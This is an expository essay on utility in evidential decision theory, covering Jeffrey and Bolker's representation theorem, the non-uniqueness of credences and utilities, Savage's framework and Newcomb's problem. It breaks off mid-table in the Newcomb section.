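# Utility in evidential decision theory: how it is defined, what it must cover, and how it might be learned

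## How evidential decision theory values an action

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Under EDT, an agent evaluates each available action by how good the world will be on average if she takes it, weighting each possibility by its probability given the action. She should then take the action with the highest average. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that ties it to an agent's preferences. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent weighs possibilities by what an action would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for.

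Philosophers mostly defend EDT as a normative theory, a theory of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants. Experiments in which people choose otherwise therefore do not refute it. The theory represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as utilities. Much of the difficulty in applying it to serious choices, especially moral ones, comes from the utilities.

### The parts of a decision problem

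A student with an exam next week has two possible actions, studying and resting. She cannot simply choose whether she passes or fails, and decision theorists call such matters states. An action together with a state gives an outcome, so there are four: study and pass, study and fail, rest and pass, and rest and fail. Strictly, an outcome is a way the action may turn out, described in all the detail that matters to its value. If she would mind a good deal about passing by only one mark, "study and pass" is too coarse and needs splitting.

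All of these are defined in terms of possible worlds. A world is a complete way things might be, including all of history. As Arif Ahmed puts it in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), each one "settles everything". A proposition is a claim that is true or false, and decision theorists identify it with the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "The student passes" is the set of all worlds in which she passes. Jeffrey treated actions as propositions too. "The student studies" differs from other propositions only in that she has the power to make it true.

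Credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It need not be based on a count of similar events. In Ahmed's example, before the 2011 Melbourne Cup, the racehorse Red Cadeaux had never run that race or faced its rival Dunaden, yet a punter could still have some degree of confidence that Red Cadeaux would win.

Conditional probability is the credence an agent gives to one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The usual definition is a ratio:

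P(O | A) = P(A and O) / P(A)

Suppose the student's credence that she will study is 0.5, and her credence that she will both study and pass is 0.45. Her credence that she will pass given that she studies is then 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9.

Some philosophers object to the denominator, P(A). Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, attributes the objection to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi: someone who is freely deciding whether to study should have no credence about whether she will, and without P(A) the ratio has no value. A remark in Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* suggests how a defender of EDT can answer this objection. Jeffrey argues that in an ordinary decision, the probability of the act changes during deliberation, but the probabilities conditional on the act do not. If the student's credence in studying drops from 0.5 to 0.2, her credence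 in studying and passing drops to 0.18, and the ratio is still 0.9. EDT needs only that ratio, so a defender can treat the conditional credence as basic and leave the credence in the act as vague as deliberation makes it.

### The formula and the student

With these parts in place, the value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is the utility of an outcome, the value the agent gives it. P(O | A) is her credence in that outcome given that she takes the action. For any one action these credences add up to 1, so V(A) is a weighted average, which mathematicians call an expectation, and it can never lie above the best outcome or below the worst. Jeffrey's own name for it was desirability.

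Suppose resting is worth 10 to the student if she passes and 0 if she fails. Studying is worth 2 less in each case, which is 8 if she passes and −2 if she fails. She thinks her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she rests.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 (credence 0.9) | −2 (credence 0.1) |
| Rest | 10 (credence 0.4) | 0 (credence 0.6) |

V(study) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.0

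V(rest) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0

She should study. Note that an expectation of 7.0 is not a prediction, since no outcome of studying is worth 7.

The entries in the table may be averages. Suppose that, after studying, a comfortable pass is worth 10 and a narrow one 7, and that their probabilities given study are 0.3 and 0.6. Together they contribute 3.0 + 4.2 = 7.2 to the value of studying, the same as the single entry of 8 with probability 0.9. In this version the 10 and the 7 are utilities, and the 8 is the desirability of the proposition "she studies and passes". V(A) is the same however finely the agent divides the possibilities, provided that she values each coarse possibility at the probability-weighted average of its parts.

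One argument for resting uses what decision theorists call dominance reasoning. The student will either pass or fail. If she is going to pass, resting gives her 10 and studying gives her 8. If she is going to fail, resting gives her 0 and studying gives her −2. Resting is better by 2 either way, so she should rest. Briggs (2014) discusses the exam case in the lecture notes *Causal Decision Theory*, under the heading "A Fatalist Fallacy".

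The dominance argument fails because the student's probability of passing differs between studying and resting. If it were the same number q in both cases, studying would be worth 8q − 2(1 − q), which is 10q − 2, and resting would be worth 10q, so resting would be better by 2 for every q. Now let q be her chance of passing if she studies and r her chance if she rests. Studying is worth 10q − 2 and resting is worth 10r, so studying is better whenever q exceeds r by more than 0.2. For this student the difference is 0.5, which adds 5 to the value of studying, while the effort subtracts 2. The dominance argument omits the 5. If she had a better memory and a 0.75 chance of passing without any work, resting would be the right choice, at 7.5 against 7.0.

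An older way to repair the argument is to use states that do not depend on the action, as the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard one in economics, requires. Passing and failing do depend on it, but if studying never does harm, the student can replace them with three states: she would pass either way (0.4), she would pass only if she studied (0.5), or she would fail either way (0.1). Resting is better in the first and last states and studying is better in the second, so neither action dominates, and the expected values are again 7.0 for studying and 4.0 for resting. However, Savage hoped to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, and Steele and Stefánsson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that choosing suitable states requires already knowing which ones the agent believes to be independent of her acts. Jeffrey's formula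 does not require independent states, so the student can still describe the problem in terms of passing and failing.

CDT leads to the same choice here, because studying is evidence of passing by helping to cause it. The two theories can lead to different choices when an action is evidence of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes.

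### Choosing by the news

Ahmed summarizes EDT as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." While the student thinks she is equally likely to study or rest, her prospects are worth 0.5 × 7.0 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 5.5. Learning for certain that she will study would be good news, raising that value by 1.5 to 7.0, and learning that she will rest would be bad news, lowering it by 1.5 to 4.0. Ranking her actions by V therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how good the news would be, which is why Ahmed calls V "news value".

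News value is the average utility of the worlds in which the news is true, not the pleasure of hearing it. If a student cares only about her exam, her mood on hearing the news doesn't affect its value. Events other than actions also have news value. Jeffrey notes that someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they cannot affect the weather, and the same formula measures that preference.

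Some philosophers find it odd to treat one's own actions as news. Steele and Stefánsson observe that it is as if the agent assessed her options from a third-person point of view, which they regard as arguably a weakness, though perhaps one without consequence. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a simple reason to treat actions as news anyway. Someone who wants to know how much utility she would get from an action is interested only in the worlds where she performs it, and the probability of a state within those worlds is its probability conditional on the action.

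### What a utility number means

Most decision theorists now read utility as a measure of preference, though the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of what is objectively better. The formula works with either reading. Utility is different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not. Utility need not be pleasure or self-interest either, since a parent may give more utility to a world in which the child lives and the parent dies than to the reverse.

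The sizes of the gaps between utilities must be meaningful, because the order of preference alone is not enough to determine which action is best. If the student's value for studying and passing dropped from 8 to 3, her four outcomes would keep their order, but studying would be worth only 2.5 and she should rest. Briggs makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

The zero and unit of a utility scale, however, are arbitrary. If all the student's original utilities are multiplied by 3 and increased by 100, studying is worth 121 and resting 112, so the theory still recommends studying. Replacing every utility U with a × U + b, where a is greater than zero, never changes the theory's advice. It is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes also preserve the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, going from resting and failing to studying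 and passing adds four fifths as much utility as going from resting and failing to resting and passing. But it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another or, without further assumptions, to say that one person's 10 equals someone else's.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the gaps, an idea the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proposed in 1926. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate it with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is therefore 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where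 they are 1 and 5. Similarly, the student's 8 means that she finds "study and pass" as good as a lottery with a 5/6 chance of her best outcome (10) and a 1/6 chance of her worst (−2).

The procedure assumes that people value a lottery at its average. One argument for this assumption appeals to the long run. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz considers a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it a thousand times will almost certainly make an average profit close to 10p per bet. But the argument weakens when losses carry over from one bet to the next. An investment with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold, and otherwise nothing, doubles one's money on average, but an investor who stakes everything on such an investment ten times in a row has about a one in ten million chance of avoiding ruin.

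Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a different answer in 1944. They laid down four conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their ranking.

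They proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the lotteries as she does. They also proved that this function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. So an agent whose preferences meet the conditions ranks lotteries by their average utility, even if she has never calculated it.

Critics have attacked most of the conditions, especially independence. Schwarz gives a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Many people prefer a bet that pays £1,200 on green alone to one that pays £1,000 on green or blue, with nothing on red in either bet. If £1,000 on red is added to both bets, many of them switch, because the second bet now pays £1,000 for certain. Independence rules out the switch because both bets changed in the same way, and no assignment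 of utilities to sums of money fits both choices. One reply is that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. A person who turns down a certain £1,000 and then draws blue has nothing and also regrets her choice, which may well be worse than merely having nothing. This reply saves independence by including more in the outcome, but it is not obvious how much should be included.

The lotteries also come with stated chances, whereas the student has only her own credences. Jeffrey and Bolker found axioms under which preferences among propositions yield both credences and desirabilities.

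### Two inputs

The formula uses both credence and utility, but an agent does not correct them in the same way. If the student learns that only six in ten of those who studied last year passed, she has a reason to lower her 0.9. She could not learn from such a record that passing after a week's work is worth 8 rather than 3. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, distinguishes two similar kinds of ignorance: not knowing whether the pills one is about to give a friend are painkillers or rat poison, and not knowing whether an action is permissible even when one knows exactly what it would lead to. Hedden defines expected moral value with the same formula, replacing the agent's preference for an outcome with the outcome's moral goodness. The second kind of ignorance then concerns U, which the formula takes as given.

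Several questions about U follow. Can an agent's preferences determine it without ready-made lotteries? Does a moral utility function make it any easier to accept EDT's advice when an act is only a sign of a good result? If a doctor has one kidney and two patients, is the outcome only who gets the kidney, or does it also include how the doctor chose? Must utility cover whole futures, even endless ones in which an agent can always put off pressing a button? Jean-Paul Sartre's student had serious reasons both to stay with his mother and to leave to fight, and no obvious common scale for comparing them. An agent may also be unsure what is good, and then it matters whether she can learn it as she acts, and how much an observer could work out from her choices.

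## Jeffrey and Bolker: measuring utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility requires lotteries with stated chances. But few of the things people care about come with stated chances, and many could never be prizes in a lottery. In 1965 Jeffrey proposed deriving an agent's credences and desirabilities together from the agent's preferences among ordinary propositions, such as "it is sunny tomorrow" and "I take the job". Bolker had worked out the mathematics in his Harvard dissertation that year, and published it for mathematicians in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

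### One rule for every proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, belief and desire have the same objects. An agent has some credence that it will rain, and she also finds rain good or bad to some degree. To find the desirability of a proposition A, divide it into parts A₁, A₂ and so on, such that exactly one of them is true if A is. Jeffrey's equation is then

V(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) × V(Aᵢ)

This has the same form as the formula for the value of an action, but A can now be any proposition the agent thinks possible. V also now appears on both sides, because the values of the parts may themselves be averages.

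Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of getting cramp depends on how likely she is to drown. Suppose that the water may be warm or cold, and that a swimmer's values, with her credences given that she swims, are these:

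| | Warm water | Cold water |
|---|---|---|
| No cramp | 20 (credence 0.4) | 10 (credence 0.4) |
| Cramp | −10 (credence 0.1) | −20 (credence 0.1) |

The swim is worth 8 + 4 − 1 − 2 = 9. She could also divide it into swimming without cramp, which is worth 15 and has credence 0.8, and swimming with cramp, which is worth −15 and has credence 0.2. The weighted average is again 9. If she instead divides it into a warm swim worth 14 and a cold one worth 4, each with credence 0.5, the average is still 9.

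The desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how the agent divides it into incompatible cases. If A and B are incompatible, the desirability of "A or B" multiplied by its credence equals the sum of the same products for A and for B. The credence of "A or B" is also the sum of the credences of A and B. Desirability is the first sum divided by the second, and neither sum changes when the agent groups the cases differently.

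Because credences enter into every desirability, some natural inferences about preference are invalid. In *Decision*, Jeffrey considers someone who prefers death to dishonor. One might infer that this person would rather learn "I am not dishonored" than "I am not dead". Jeffrey's numbers show otherwise:

| | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonored | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonored | 0.33 | 1 |
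| Dishonored, not dead | 0.01 | −100 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 10 |

Death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonor −2.9, so death is preferable to dishonor. But "not dead" is also preferable to "not dishonored", with a desirability of 6.8 compared with 5.5. The person intends to die if dishonored, so learning that they will be alive tomorrow almost rules out dishonor as well.

### Savage's lemonade

Savage's theory separates belief from desire by giving the agent credences about states and utilities for outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and its value is the average utility of those outcomes, weighted by her credences in the states. Savage proved that preferences meeting his axioms determine her credences uniquely, and her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

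Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including many that don't correspond to anything she could do. He needs these functions because he measures credence by bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. To compare any two events this way, she must be able to attach any prize to either.

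Steele and Stefánsson show the difficulty with a choice between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, but Savage's axioms require an outcome to be equally good in every state. The outcomes therefore have to mention the weather, as in "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Two drinks and two kinds of weather make four such outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways of assigning one outcome to the hot state and one to the cold state. Only four of these make sense: lemonade in any weather, cocoa in any weather, lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold, or the reverse. The other 12 are nonsensical, such as those that assign "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" to the cold state. Finer descriptions increase the proportion of nonsensical assignments. For example, adding mild weather as a third state gives 216 assignments, of which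 eight make sense.

The problem also arises in ordinary decisions. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. The obvious states are good and poor health, and the obvious outcomes are amounts of income. But a given income may be worth more to her when she is sick, because she has to pay for help, or less, because she enjoys it less. To give each outcome a constant value, she would have to include in its description the support she can expect from her family, the public services available and her own state of mind. Being insured may also make her less careful. Her health could then depend on her choice, and she would have to replace "good health" and "poor health" with the genetic and environmental factors behind them. Bradley thinks she could usually meet any one of Savage's requirements by describing the problem carefully,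 but that meeting all of them at once is very difficult.

In defense of Savage's framework, Steele and Stefánsson cite an argument by the philosopher James Dreier that the nonsensical acts matter less than they seem to. The framework can also work with fewer of them. Savage assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), Gaifman and Liu proved that two constant acts of different value are enough, provided that the agent assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

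Jeffrey's agent does not need these acts. If she can consider two propositions, she can also consider "both", "either" and "not the first", but she does not have to consider every pairing of a state with an outcome. Jeffrey leaves contradictions, such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and it is cold", out of the ranking.

### Bolker's theorem

Bolker showed that if an agent's propositions and her preferences among them meet six conditions, then there are credences and desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's equation, with the desirabilities ranking the propositions as she does.

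- Atomlessness: every possible proposition divides into narrower possible ones.
- Completeness of the algebra: for any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, there is a proposition that at least one of them is true.
- Ordering: the agent can rank any two possible propositions, ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and a sequence of ever wider or ever narrower propositions closes in on A, then from some point on the propositions in the sequence are better than B too. The same holds with "worse" for "better".
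- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each.
- Impartiality: let A and B be incompatible and equally good. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and not equally good, then the same is true for every such C.

The requirements that the algebra be atomless and complete concern how many propositions the agent can distinguish. A coin is enough to make it atomless, since she can divide "it rains" by whether the next toss lands heads, divide each part by the toss after that, and so on indefinitely. A single world can't be divided, so Bolker's algebra contains no single worlds and his theorem requires no utilities for them.

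Ordering is also demanding, because it requires an agent to be able to compare any two prospects. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in allowing gaps in an agent's preferences, so long as she could fill them without violating the other conditions. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, uses this idea to argue for Bolker's assumptions over Savage's. Someone who has never thought about the hundredth toss of a coin could easily extend her preferences to cover it, but she has no comparable way to extend them to an act that she regards as impossible.

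Averaging is the most natural of the conditions. Someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two. The condition follows from Jeffrey's equation, because V(A or B) is an average of V(A) and V(B). It is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, and does not directly conflict with the choices in Allais's puzzle. Independence applies to mixtures of A and B in any proportion, whereas averaging applies only to the mixture given by the agent's existing credences in A and B.

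Impartiality is harder to justify. It is easiest to understand as a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose that A and B are each worth 0 to an agent and C is worth 10, and that her credences are 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. Then "A or C" is worth 5 and "B or C" is worth 4. She prefers "A or C" because A is less probable than B and so gets less weight relative to C. If A and B were equally probable, she would be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C she uses.

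This explanation assumes that she already values a disjunction at its average, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted this in *The Logic of Decision*, writing that "The axiom is there because we need it" and that its justification was a prior belief in the result to be derived from it. Broome finds this unsatisfactory but points out that the same is true of one of Savage's axioms, which says that the size of a prize makes no difference to which event an agent would rather bet on. In a 1998 talk in Jeffrey's honor, Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Without impartiality, some rankings obey averaging but do not come from any single pair of credences and utilities.

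### Why preferences do not fix utility

In the holiday example without a lottery, a traveler might find Bangkok exactly as good as "Cardiff or Amsterdam". If her credence in Cardiff, given that she goes to one of the two, is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If that credence is 1/2, Bangkok's utility is halfway between them. Her indifference is consistent with both. Her other preferences may rule out some combinations of credence and utility, but Bolker proved that even a complete preference ranking generally leaves many possible.

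The alternatives follow a simple rule, with a structure that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested to Jeffrey. Start with credences P and utilities U, choose four constants a, b, c and d, and let

P′ = P × (cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

The constants must meet three constraints. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which preserves the order of preference. Second, cU + d must be greater than 0 everywhere, so that no credence becomes zero or negative. Third, c times the desirability of the proposition that is true in every world, plus d, must equal 1, so that the new credences add up to 1. If c is 0, then d must be 1. In that case the credences stay the same, and only the zero and unit of utility change. Nonzero values of c are unique to Jeffrey's theory.

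Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two bad ones with utility −1 and two good ones with utility 1, so the average utility is 0. The values a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 satisfy the constraints. The factor cU + d is then 1/2 in a bad world and 3/2 in a good one.

| | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bad world | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
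| Each good world | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

The four worlds make up 15 possible propositions. Their desirabilities before and after the change are:

| Worlds in the proposition | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad | −1 | −2 |
| Two bad, one good | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| As many bad as good | 0 | 0 |
| One bad, two good | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| Only good | 1 | 2/3 |

All the numbers except 0 have changed, but the order is the same. The order is always preserved because a proposition with old desirability V has new desirability (aV + b) / (cV + d), which increases with V whenever the constants meet the constraints. Four worlds are too few for Bolker's theorem, but dividing each of them by an endless series of irrelevant coin tosses would give an atomless version of the example with the same result.

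The agent's total credence in the good worlds is 1/2 in the old description and 3/4 in the new one. The descriptions even differ in which of two propositions is more probable. In the old one, the two bad worlds together are more probable than one particular good world (1/2 against 1/4), but in the new one they are less probable (1/4 against 3/8). With the other constants unchanged, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and the total credence in the good worlds is (1 + c)/2. The agent's preferences among these 15 propositions are therefore compatible with any credence in the good worlds strictly between 0 and 1.

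The descriptions also differ in the gaps between utilities. In the old one, the step from −1 to 0 is as large as the step from 0 to 1. In the new one, the lower step is 2 and the upper step is 2/3, so the lower is three times as large. Gaps matter to a decision when credences stay fixed, as in the example of studying and resting. Here the credences change too, and their change cancels out the change in the gaps.

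Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, interpret this as a trade between optimism and contentment. In their example, Eve is waiting to hear whether a journal has rejected her paper, asked for a revision or accepted it. Suppose she finds "revision" exactly as good as "rejection or acceptance". She may think the three outcomes equally likely, with utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Or she may be more optimistic, with credences 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and more content with a revision, with utilities 0, 3/4 and 1. Samet and Schmeidler give both sets of numbers as representations of the same preferences. They also show that some beliefs are the same in every representation, such as Eve's credence that a particular editor handled the paper given that it was accepted, provided she does not care who handled an accepted paper.

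Preferences can even leave open whether an agent treats her action as evidence. In a case from Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex*, a traveler must go left or right without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. If all four combinations have credence 1/4, going left is worth 0.25, going right is worth −0.25, and neither is evidence of which world she is in. With the same four constants as before, her credence in Left World becomes 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right. Going left is now worth 2/9 and going right −2/7, so she should still go left, but her choice is now evidence of which world she is in. Both versions represent the same preferences, so her preferences alone cannot show whether she treats her choice as evidence.

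### Repairs, and whether the theory needs them

The credences become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. In the example with four worlds, the factor 1 + U/2 is positive only when U is above −2. Without limits on desirability, any positive c makes the factor negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c does the same for some sufficiently good one. So c has to be 0, and only the zero and unit of utility remain arbitrary.

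Savage's theory cannot allow unbounded utilities, because an agent who had them could construct a gamble of infinite value, like the St. Petersburg game, in which the prizes double as their chances halve. Jeffrey's theory does not rule them out, because his agent need not rank arbitrarily constructed gambles, but it is hard to know whether a person has them. Broome complains that Bolker and Jeffrey never explain intuitively what is special about unbounded preferences. Such preferences cannot have a best or worst proposition, but some bounded preferences have neither. A utility function that is unbounded in only one direction does not show that the preferences are unbounded, because a bounded function can represent the same preferences. For instance, the constants in the worked example turn utilities that rise without limit into utilities that approach 2.

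Joyce solves this problem by also asking the agent how likely she finds some propositions compared with others. In the example with four worlds, one comparison is enough. If she judges a particular bad world to be exactly as likely as a particular good one, then 1 − c = 1 + c, so c is 0. In general, Joyce adds axioms about these comparisons to Bolker's axioms. Together they yield unique credences, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

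Bradley instead adds conditionals, such as "if it is hot, I drink lemonade", to the propositions the agent has preferences among. Steele and Stefánsson report that he proved in 1998 that uniqueness is restored if the preferences among these conditionals obey some further axioms. This makes Jeffrey's theory more like Savage's, since a set of conditionals can describe what an act leads to in each state. Bradley's later book uses conditionals to reintroduce acts of that kind. Samet and Schmeidler reintroduce acts more directly, and obtain a unique pair of credences and utilities by comparing the agent's preferences among propositions across many different acts.

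Many economists would regard the lack of uniqueness as a serious defect. They have traditionally been wary of claims about beliefs that go beyond what preferences can establish, since they hold that behavior directly reveals only preferences. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey. Joyce, by contrast, thinks it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, and argues that anyone who tries must assume far too much about preferences, as Savage did. The case of someone indifferent between all outcomes also supports Joyce. Such a person would have no preferences from which to infer beliefs, but could surely still think rain more likely than snow. One reader of a recent online defense of Jeffrey's framework suggested dispensing with Bolker's theorem, taking credence and desirability as equally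 basic, and adopting Jeffrey's equation as an axiom.

The lack of uniqueness doesn't matter to an agent deciding what to do, because she has her own credences and every equivalent description of her preferences recommends the same action. It causes more trouble for anyone who wants to use her utilities for something else. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then social utility can be the sum of individual utilities. Broome shows that this can fail in Jeffrey's theory, because it may be impossible to find equivalent descriptions in which everyone has the same credences. To restore the result, he has to assume that everyone's preferences are unbounded and largely independent of everyone else's. An observer trying to learn a person's values from preferences alone faces the same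 difficulty, since what looks like a strong desire may be a weaker one combined with a different belief.

### An agent inside her own picture of the world

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives another reason to prefer Jeffrey's framework to Savage's. The paper treats an agent as part of the physical world and sets two requirements for any framework that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. The framework should be rich, so that it includes every proposition the agent can consider, even those about herself. It should also be austere, so that it does not make her rank anything she is certain cannot happen.

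They argue that Savage's theory fails both requirements. His agent has credences only about states, which don't include her own acts, so she has no credence in "I will go for a walk". She must also rank acts she considers absurd, such as one that produces a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will go for a walk" is a proposition like any other, and the agent doesn't have to rank the absurd acts.

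This is not an argument for EDT over CDT. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish a framework, which describes an agent's beliefs and desires, from a rule for choosing. EDT is one such rule, and a causal decision theorist can use the same propositions and evaluate actions differently. Joyce's theorem supports this, since he derives both theories from one set of axioms and distinguishes them only by how the agent should suppose that an action is performed.

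A reader of the 2025 post replied that Savage's theory can also be rich if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "outcome". But if the states include "I go out", Savage's agent has to rank a function that assigns "I stay at home" to that state, so the theory becomes richer but less austere. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, agrees that people can have credences about the acts they are considering, and thinks this causes serious problems for philosophers who use Savage-style theorems to explain what credences are. But he doubts that Jeffrey's theorem is an easy replacement.

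Austerity has a drawback too, since people often say they should have done something else even when they are certain they did not do it. Herrmann and colleagues reply that many such remarks are really about future choices. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one with $100 in it and one with nothing, and learns after each choice what both rooms contained. They can then say "I should have entered the other room" to express a lesson about which room to enter next time.

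The reply does not cover every case. Joyce discusses an agent who is certain that she will take one action, and who wants to explain that it is better than a second action, which is better than a third. Jeffrey's equation divides by the credence in an action. Since she gives the second and third actions credence 0, neither has a desirability, and she cannot say which is better. Jeffrey responded by distinguishing her desirabilities before she decides from those she has afterward. This allows her to say that she is better off for having decided as she did, but not to compare the actions she has ruled out. Joyce takes conditional credence as basic, so that the probability of an outcome given an action can have a value even when the action has credence 0. The agent can then rank the actions she is certain she will not take, but she must give desirabilities to propositions that a strictly austere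 theory would leave out.

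## Newcomb's problem and its moral version

Joyce derived EDT and CDT from one set of axioms, so it should be possible to say exactly where they differ. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent has a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would one-box. She knows all this, and she thinks the predictor forecasts correctly for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. For simplicity, each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

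### Two calculations

EDT uses her credences conditional on each action:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

She should take one box, even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. If its accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, so one-boxing is better when p is above 0.5005.

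But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. Causal expected value therefore replaces the conditional credence P(O | A) with her credence in a counterfactual:

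C(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × U(O)

Here A □→ O stands for "if I were to do A, O would happen". In judging such a claim she holds the past fixed, and does not reason backward that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. Suppose she is undecided, with credence 0.5 in each choice. Her credence that the million is there is then also 0.5, and

C(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

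C(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Spencer and Wells prove in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that two-boxing would lead by 1,000 whatever her credence that the box contains the million. The reasoning resembles the student's argument for resting before her exam, but it is much harder to fault, because studying helps to cause a pass, whereas choosing a box doesn't affect its contents.

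The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he wrote that one-boxers reason that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, while two-boxers reason that if they took only one, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. In *Causal Decision Theory*, published the same year, Lewis accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT can recommend an act because it is a sign of something good, even if a different act would do more good. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 for evidence that she will get a million, which she did nothing to bring about.

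### Which term changes

The two calculations can be set side by side:

| Outcome | Utility | Credence in EDT | Credence in CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, nothing there | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 1,001,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, nothing there | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

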